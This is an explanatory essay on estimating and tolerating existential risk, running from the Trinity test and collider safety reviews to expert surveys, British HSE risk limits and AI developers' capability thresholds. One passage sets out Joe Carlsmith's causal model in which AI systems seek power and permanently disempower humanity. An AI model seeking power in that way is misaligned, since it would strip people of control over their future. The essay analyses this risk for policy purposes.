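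The rule must also cover the dangers of obeying it. If abandoning a technology leaves the world more exposed to pandemics or war, refusing to deploy it does not avoid existential risk. The rule must also apply only to credible threats. Otherwise it would forbid almost everything, since people can imagine how nearly any new technology could lead to disaster.

In the invented decision, these conditions support a flat refusal to deploy now, whatever profit the firm would lose, because waiting halves the danger and keeps more than 99% of the benefits. They support a permanent ban much less. A ban would cost a large part of a year's world output, and the firm would need to be confident that the technology would not have made humanity safer in some other way.

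## How can the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe be estimated?

Most methods for weighing risks need a probability, but nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction by counting past cases. Physicists faced this problem when they had to decide whether an experiment could destroy the world. People were still arguing about their estimates decades later, even though the physicists understood their experiments far better than anyone understands the future of AI.

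### The Trinity test

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. He feared that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to discuss this possibility with Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report Compton's recollection that the two men wanted more experiments to rule out the danger. Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, calculated that the reaction was very unlikely. But when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

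The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the following year. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Fusing nitrogen releases energy, but electrons pick up some of the heat and give it off as X-rays, which escape through the air instead of heating the next region. The physicists called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". The reaction dies out as long as this ratio stays above 1.

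The physicists had no measurements of the fusion rate, so they deliberately assumed a very high one, and the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell as low as about 1.6. In a comment printed with Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the historian Alex Wellerstein says they found this uncomfortable, given the uncertainties, but adds that the factor fell that low only at many tens of billions of degrees. Nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million. The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. It also conceded that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

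Physicists did that work over the next three decades. A group under Gregory Breit redid the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. Experiments at Oak Ridge showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the ocean would take a bomb of 200 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains. This is very strong evidence that Trinity was safe, but most of it came after the test.

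None of these calculations produced a probability. The famous figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine interview with Compton. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, could find no way to derive such a figure from LA-602. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had also told Horgan in 1991 that Compton never saw the calculations. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was by then playing down how worried people had been in 1945.

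Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton probably said what Buck reported and thought a risk of about three in a million was just acceptable in wartime. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Horgan's retelling changes the figure to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

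In 1999, newspapers asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together, could end the world. The laboratory's reviewers considered three ways this might happen. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might tip empty space into a more stable state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could absorb ordinary nuclei until it had converted the whole planet.

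Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. For a strangelet (a small lump of strange matter) to be dangerous, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough to matter, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to carry a negative charge. Experts thought each of these unlikely.

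The reviewers also looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have collided with matter for billions of years. About 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, without changing the state of space. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the chance that it would trigger such a change is below about 2 × 10^−36.

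Strangelets were harder to rule out this way. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move so fast that it would probably break up, whereas a collider might produce one almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. From this, the paper derived an upper bound of 2 × 10^−9 on the probability of catastrophe for each year that RHIC ran.

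Kent multiplied the bounds for a ten-year run by the world's population, then about 6 billion.

| Evidence against a strangelet disaster | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon's survival, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10^−11 | 0.12 |
| The rate of supernovae | 2 × 10^−8 | 120 |
| The Moon's survival, most cautious assumptions | 10^−5 | 60,000 |

Kent argued that Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10^−8 on the risk of RHIC destroying the Earth was not reassuring by itself, because it allowed for an expected 120 deaths, and no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill that many people. He scaled up British limits on radiation accidents to the world's population and got a limit of about 10^−15 a year, far below the bound. Dar and colleagues had written that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but if the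 true risk were at their bound, running it for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

The Moon's survival is only weak evidence that the risk from RHIC is below the bounds based on the Moon. If the risk were exactly at one of those bounds, then on the same assumptions cosmic rays would have produced an average of one dangerous strangelet there over the Moon's whole history. The chance of producing none would be e^(−1), or 37%, so the Moon's survival would not be surprising. Rejecting a risk with 95% confidence requires an expected number of about three, which makes each bound about three times higher.

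Alvaro De Rújula, who also led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He had a point, because the bound is only an upper limit. The observations are consistent with zero risk, as the theory predicts, so 120 is not a forecast of deaths. But physicists had offered the bounds as sufficient reassurance, and testing that claim means checking the worst case they allow. The Brookhaven reviewers at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped such language after Kent objected, and their revised paper bases its safety argument on theory. As Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version.

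CERN commissioned a similar review before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and 10^31 across the visible universe. The Earth's survival alone would limit the risk only to roughly 1 in 100,000 per programme, no better than the weakest bound for RHIC. It is also biased evidence, because nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The stars provide a much larger sample without that bias. To address the risk from slow black holes, the reviewers cited the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones.

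A safety review of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) concluded that black holes from the collider presented "no conceivable danger". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, objects that this conclusion goes further than the technical paper behind it, whose argument ultimately relied on eight particular white dwarfs. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote both the review and the technical paper, put the chance of disaster below 10^−40 in a talk quoted in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

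### When the safety argument may be wrong

A figure like 10^−40 assumes that the argument behind it contains no mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for one. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the safety argument is sound, the total risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The probability of a catastrophe is the risk if the safety argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed. A safety report gives only the first of these four numbers.

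Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report's figure were 10^−40 instead, the total would hardly change.

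A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal scrutinised its papers as closely as the top journals do. The supernova argument about strangelets has around 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound.

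"Probing the Improbable" sorts the possible flaws in a risk estimate into mistakes of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he badly underestimated the age of the Earth, because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats it. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. The modelling example is the most relevant to the Trinity test because it involves Los Alamos, the laboratory that had correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, its physicists expected a bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 4–8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one type of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

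Corrections to safety arguments can also contain mistakes. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that earlier arguments had ignored the bias that arises because we could only have observed our own survival. They used the Earth's fairly late formation to calculate a new bound, and from it put the risk from colliders below 10^−12 a year. Ord and colleagues presented this as a correction of a flawed argument. But in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the correction contained a fundamental error, because if catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate after they form, a planet's date of formation reveals nothing about that rate.

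The hardest number to estimate is the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. Their view seems too strict, because a mistake in a safety proof does not make the technology dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues made a similar point about strangelets: the odd assumptions that would invalidate the evidence from cosmic rays would not make a collider any more likely to produce one. A figure well below 0.15% may be defensible, but it needs an argument, and the official reviews did not try to give one.

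A second argument helps most when it would still hold if the first failed. The safety case for the LHC worked this way. Any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If both claims were wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed dense stars, which still exist. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can, that another try to show that the danger is real, and that each criticise the other's work.

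The correction matters much less when the original estimate is high. If the invented firm's engineers put the risk at 1%, and there is a 10% chance that their reasoning is flawed and the true risk is 5%, the overall estimate is 1.4%. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower. With AI, the main problem is that estimates range from almost nothing to above 50%.

### Surveys, tournaments and causal models

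The simplest way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to ask people who work on AI. In the best-known survey, from 2023, 1,321 of the 2,778 AI researchers answered a question about the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% for a similar question put to the audience at a Harvard event. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, so the difference probably reflects who was asked more than how large the risk is.

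The answers also depend on the wording, as Lashkari pointed out, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects, and nobody can check these forecasts in time to learn from them. Individual experts' figures are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objected that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them.

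*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question. The models learned from human writing, including writing about these surveys, so their answers are not independent evidence.

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by choosing people with a record of accuracy and asking them to explain their reasoning. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate at predicting short-term events. They argued in teams and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the two groups' estimates would converge,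 but the estimates stayed apart. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

Results so far haven't shown whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters did so by more, giving the advances that happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. That is a reason to move some way towards the experts' estimates, though forecasting the pace of AI progress well doesn't guarantee a good estimate of whether AI will kill everyone.

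The Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel new questions in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that within five years AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
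| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and an AI that took permanent control without killing many people would not count. As in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the threshold greatly affects the answer. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The comparison between the rows is the most useful new result. It suggests that much of the disagreement about risk may be about the pace of progress, which people can observe.

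A causal model breaks a catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published one for existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. He estimated a 65% chance that people would be able to build AI systems capable of powerful, independent planning, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, 65% that some systems would seek power in very harmful ways, 40% that this would permanently disempower humanity, and 95% that this outcome would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

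Small changes to the steps in this chain compound. Raising every step by ten percentage points (and the last to 100%) gives 12.7%, while lowering every step by ten points gives 1.6%. The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe and omits others, such as people using AI to make a pathogen. Leaving out a route is the same kind of mistake as leaving out the lithium at Castle Bravo. Still, a causal model has an advantage over a survey, because two people who disagree can find the step where they differ and look for evidence about it. Experiments could test some of the steps in physics, whereas every step in Carlsmith's model rests on judgement.

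*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues against the view, held by some people, that decision-makers should ignore all such numbers. It cites the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use rough judgements because nothing better exists.

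### Choosing without an exact probability

Robust decision making starts from the options instead of the probability. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it for long-term problems such as planning water supplies under climate change. Analysts calculate how each option performs in many possible futures, often thousands. They then look for the conditions under which each option does badly, and for options that do reasonably well almost everywhere. No one has to judge how likely those conditions are until the end.

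In the hypothetical decision, the most important unknown is the risk of extinction if the firm deploys now. The table leaves out the recall and assumes that delay always halves this risk.

| Risk if the firm deploys now | Deploy now | Delay two years | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | **$0.8 trillion** | $1.2 trillion | $100 trillion |
| 0.1% | $8 trillion | **$4.8 trillion** | $100 trillion |
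| 1% | $80 trillion | **$40.8 trillion** | $100 trillion |
| 5% | $400 trillion | $200.8 trillion | **$100 trillion** |

Deploying now has the lowest expected loss if the risk is below 0.02%, delaying has the lowest between 0.02% and about 2.5%, and abandoning has the lowest above that. The range for delay spans a factor of more than 100, so a firm that knew only that the risk was between 0.05% and 2% would not need a better estimate to choose delay.

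Wrongly choosing delay also costs little within this range and slightly beyond it. An option's "regret" in a given future is its loss minus the loss from the best option. For every risk from zero to 2.5%, the regret from delay is at most $0.8 trillion. By comparison, the regret from deploying now is about $79 trillion if the risk is really 2%, and the regret from abandonment is about $100 trillion if the risk is really close to zero. The regret from delay grows much larger at higher risks, reaching $100 trillion at a risk of about 5%, so someone who thought 10% was plausible could not call delay robust.

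The firm's board may not need experts to settle their disagreements either. Suppose two groups put the risk from the firm's technology at 3% and 0.38%, the tournament's figures for AI as a whole. The first group would abandon the technology and the second would delay it. A board that trusted them equally would use the average, 1.69%, and delay. It would prefer to abandon the technology only if it gave the first group at least 80% of the weight.

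If the firm's own engineers estimate a small risk, the firm needs to correct that estimate for the chance that their argument is flawed before comparing it with these thresholds. If they report a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that their argument is flawed and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is 0.01%, and deploying now is still best. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the total is 0.05%, and the firm should wait.

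The assumption that delay halves the risk is no more certain than the estimate of the risk itself, so a test should vary both. With the example's figures, delay is better than immediate deployment if it removes more than 0.01 percentage points of risk, and better than abandonment if it leaves a risk below 1.24%. If the initial risk is 1%, almost any useful safety work during the two years would justify the delay. If it is 5%, the work would have to remove about three-quarters of the risk, and the firm would need good evidence that it could.

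## How much existential risk is tolerable?

A government could set a risk threshold, a level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead, instead of leaving the firm to weigh costs and benefits. Regulators of factories, nuclear reactors and aircraft have used such limits for decades. They did not have extinction in mind, but their figures show how a 0.5% risk compares with what societies normally accept.

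### Britain's three bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three bands. It first set out its approach for nuclear power in 1988, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applied the approach to hazards in general. The 2001 document is now in the National Archives, but HSE wrote in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles.

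In the top band, a risk is "unacceptable whatever the level of benefits", and the activity must become safer or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the middle band, people tolerate a risk for the benefits, as long as somebody assesses it properly, reviews it regularly and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable because they are about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life.

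HSE sets the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It treats a risk at or below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. HSE chose that figure because it is tiny compared with the background risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

The upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British farming, forestry and related work was about 1 in 13,000, far below the limit for workers. The legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable has more effect. In guidance for major chemical sites, since withdrawn, HSE summarised this duty as two questions for the operator: what more could you do, and why haven't you done it? Operators must adopt a reasonable safety measure unless they can show that its cost is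 grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE did not fix the ratio of cost to benefit that counts as grossly disproportionate. In the guidance, it assumed a ratio of at least 1, rising as the risk approaches the intolerable limit, and mentioned a suggested maximum of 10.

In the invented decision, delay costs society $0.8 trillion and removes an expected loss of $40 trillion. The cost is 0.02 times the benefit, so the duty would clearly require delay. Abandoning the technology costs another $99.2 trillion and removes the remaining $40 trillion of expected loss, a ratio of about 2.5. Abandonment fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a regulator whose threshold ratio was 3 or more would demand it. This applies the duty somewhat beyond its usual scope, since inspectors normally ask about measures short of closing the plant.

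The limits on individual risk lead to the same result more directly. If the firm waits two years and then deploys, everyone alive faces a 1 in 200 chance of being killed. That is 50 times the British annual limit for the public and five times the annual limit for workers.

A limit on individual risk is also too lenient for extinction, because the limit is the same whether people die separately or all at once. A technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would just meet the British limit for the public, although the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year.

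### Reactors and airliners

Nuclear regulators set targets for the chance of a reactor accident as well as for the risk to people nearby. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online collection of safety standards, lists targets for core damage, an accident that badly damages the reactor's fuel. The target is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year in the United States and Japan, and 1 in 100,000 in France, Russia, Finland and Canada. Targets for a large release of radioactive material are 10 to 100 times stricter. The American figures are based on the standard that a plant should add less than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of death from accidents or cancer.

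A target's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the estimates compared with it. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one core per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than even the looser target. The comparison is a little unfair because many of those reactors were built before the targets existed. Regulators can still use the accident record to check whether engineers' estimates are too optimistic, but no such record can exist for extinction.

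The most famous limit is in aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American guidance from 1988 under which a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. This limit applies to each type of failure separately, so it is less strict than it seems next to the nuclear targets. Regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, and regulators divided that tenth among an assumed 100 types of failure. If all 100 were exactly at the limit, an airliner flying 3,000 hours a year would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of a catastrophic system failure each year.

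A limit on risk means little until people know what it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of rocket launches, for which American regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total permitted risk hardly changed, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. A limit on existential risk would need to specify whether it applied to one product, one company or the whole world, and over what period. Otherwise a firm could split a technology into ten releases and keep each one just below the limit.

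### Fewer accidents allowed as deaths rise

Regulators often set stricter limits for accidents that could kill many people at once. They plot the number of deaths, N, against the frequency of accidents that kill at least that many, F, and draw a line that no site should cross. HSE fixes one point on the British line: an accident that kills 50 people or more should not happen more often than once in 5,000 years at any one site. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE extended the line from that point with a slope of −1 on a logarithmic graph, so that ten times as many deaths require a frequency ten times lower. The limit is then

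F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N per year

| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million a year |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion a year |

Even if the firm could spread its 0.5% risk evenly over a century, the yearly risk would be 40 million times the limit for 8 billion deaths. Kent's limit for particle colliders, which he scaled up from British radiation rules, was about 1,000 times stricter still.

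There are good reasons not to take the figure of 1 in 800 billion literally. HSE based its line on the risk from one group of industrial sites, at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the criteria may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extending the line from 50 deaths to 8 billion multiplies the death toll by 160 million, far beyond anything the ministers considered.

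The result also depends heavily on the slope and the starting point. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites use a slope of −2 to count one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each. With that slope, the British starting point would give an extinction limit of about 1 in 10^20 a year. National limits already differ widely for much smaller death tolls. Koessler and colleagues report that, for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly frequency considered unacceptable is 1 in 10,000 under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances and 1 in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

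A regulator could also start from the background risk, as HSE did for individual deaths. HSE's broadly acceptable risk is one ten-thousandth of the background risk of death. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of very roughly one in a million a year. One ten-thousandth of that is 1 in 10 billion a year, 80 times looser than the extended British line.

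These limits would be unenforceable, because nobody could show that a new technology met them. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued about colliders, the chance of a serious flaw in a safety argument is far higher than one in a billion. Still, the firm's 0.5% risk is far above the limit that each of these methods gives. It is also over 1,600 times the limit of about three in a million that Compton reportedly accepted for the Trinity test in wartime.

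### Limits on what an AI system can do

Since AI developers cannot measure such small risks, most set limits on something easier to test. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold depends on how much computation was used to train a system. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. A capability threshold depends on what the system can do, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. A risk threshold depends on how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be.

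Training compute is the easiest of the three to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out systems that need closer study. Capabilities are a better guide, though the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a system, whether they can get access to it and how well society can defend itself. People care about the risk itself, but estimates of it are very unreliable.

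They therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds in day-to-day decisions. Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.01% yearly chance that its system helps somebody start a pandemic. It traces the steps from a user's first question to the release of a pathogen, and estimates that a system able to guide a novice through all of them would create a 0.05% chance. Safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten would lower this to 0.005%. The company would then set its capability threshold at the ability to guide a novice through every step, and require those safeguards before any system reached it.

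This method lets a company treat different dangers consistently. If its thresholds aren't based on a common level of risk, the one for cyberattacks might permit 100 times as much expected harm as the one for biological weapons without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues found that companies in 2024 mostly considered whether a capability could lead to a disaster, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can also make a threshold too strict.

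Koessler and colleagues argue against relying on risk thresholds directly, mainly because the risk estimates are poor. This is partly because companies know their systems, while governments know more about terrorists and weak points in society's defences. The group concludes that, until estimates improve, thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, crossing a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who could then have a veto.

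This is sensible for a pathogen or a cyberattack, where investigators can test some of the steps separately. It works less well for loss of control over AI, because every step in a model such as Carlsmith's rests on judgement. A capability threshold for that danger would be just as uncertain, even if the test of the capability were precise.

### What the EU and AI developers require

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways.

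The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about procedure. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, normally in terms of capabilities, including at least one their model has not reached. They must explain how they judge whether the risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and hold back or withdraw a model if the risk is too high. A template by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, follows the same sequence and adds a section on when the company expects to reach higher tiers. The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable and sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

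Anthropic used to have the firmest commitment. Under the first version of its policy, from 2023, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. This version separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits justify those risks. It still promises to delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety argument if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors, but it does not promise a delay in every case.

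Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, but sets no maximum acceptable probability for them. One of its thresholds uses numbers to measure AI's ability, but gives no probability of harm. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress in a way likely to accelerate further.

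OpenAI also bases its safeguards on capabilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new risks of "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Decoder, models with "High" capability need safeguards before deployment, while those with "Critical" capability also need them during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements to "sufficiently minimize" the risks, a standard that does not specify an acceptable probability.

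In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets the EU Code and a Californian law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines systemic risk in terms of events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. By coincidence, HSE's limit for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths. But HSE also limits such accidents to no more than one in 5,000 years, while OpenAI's definition includes no frequency.

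Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also based on capability levels. Under the September 2025 version, before the company releases a model that has reached one of those levels, it reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. That version gives no maximum probability either. All three companies have thus committed to judging whether a risk is acceptable, but none has stated in numbers how much risk it would accept.

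### When models reach the thresholds

OpenAI's thresholds faced their first serious test in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which means that with suitable tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

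This is some evidence that a capability threshold can slow a company down even when this hurts the company considerably. The threshold was not the only cause, because OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had not worked out its response in advance. The 2025 analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify what would happen at the Critical level. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds.

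Capabilities are easier to measure than risks, but the most important capabilities are still hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It has since revised the definition twice and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

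Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic's February rewrite of the policy broke promises on which people had based important decisions. Anthropic argued that if one company paused, less careful ones might set the pace. Both companies changed or began to change their rules as their models approached the limits. A company that can rewrite its own threshold has made a weaker commitment than a chemical plant that has to satisfy HSE. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk.

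### Do thresholds ignore benefits?

A fixed limit can forbid activities that do more good than harm. Like the 0.1% veto considered earlier, the British limit of 1 in 10,000 would force the invented firm to abandon its technology, and society would be $59.2 trillion worse off on average than if the firm waited two years and then deployed it. The limit would be the same for a technology that cured most diseases as for one that only made advertising more effective.

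Regulators can partly answer this by considering a technology's benefits when they choose the limit on its risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should accompany each expected death, using aviation as a model and company revenue as a measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company that made it.

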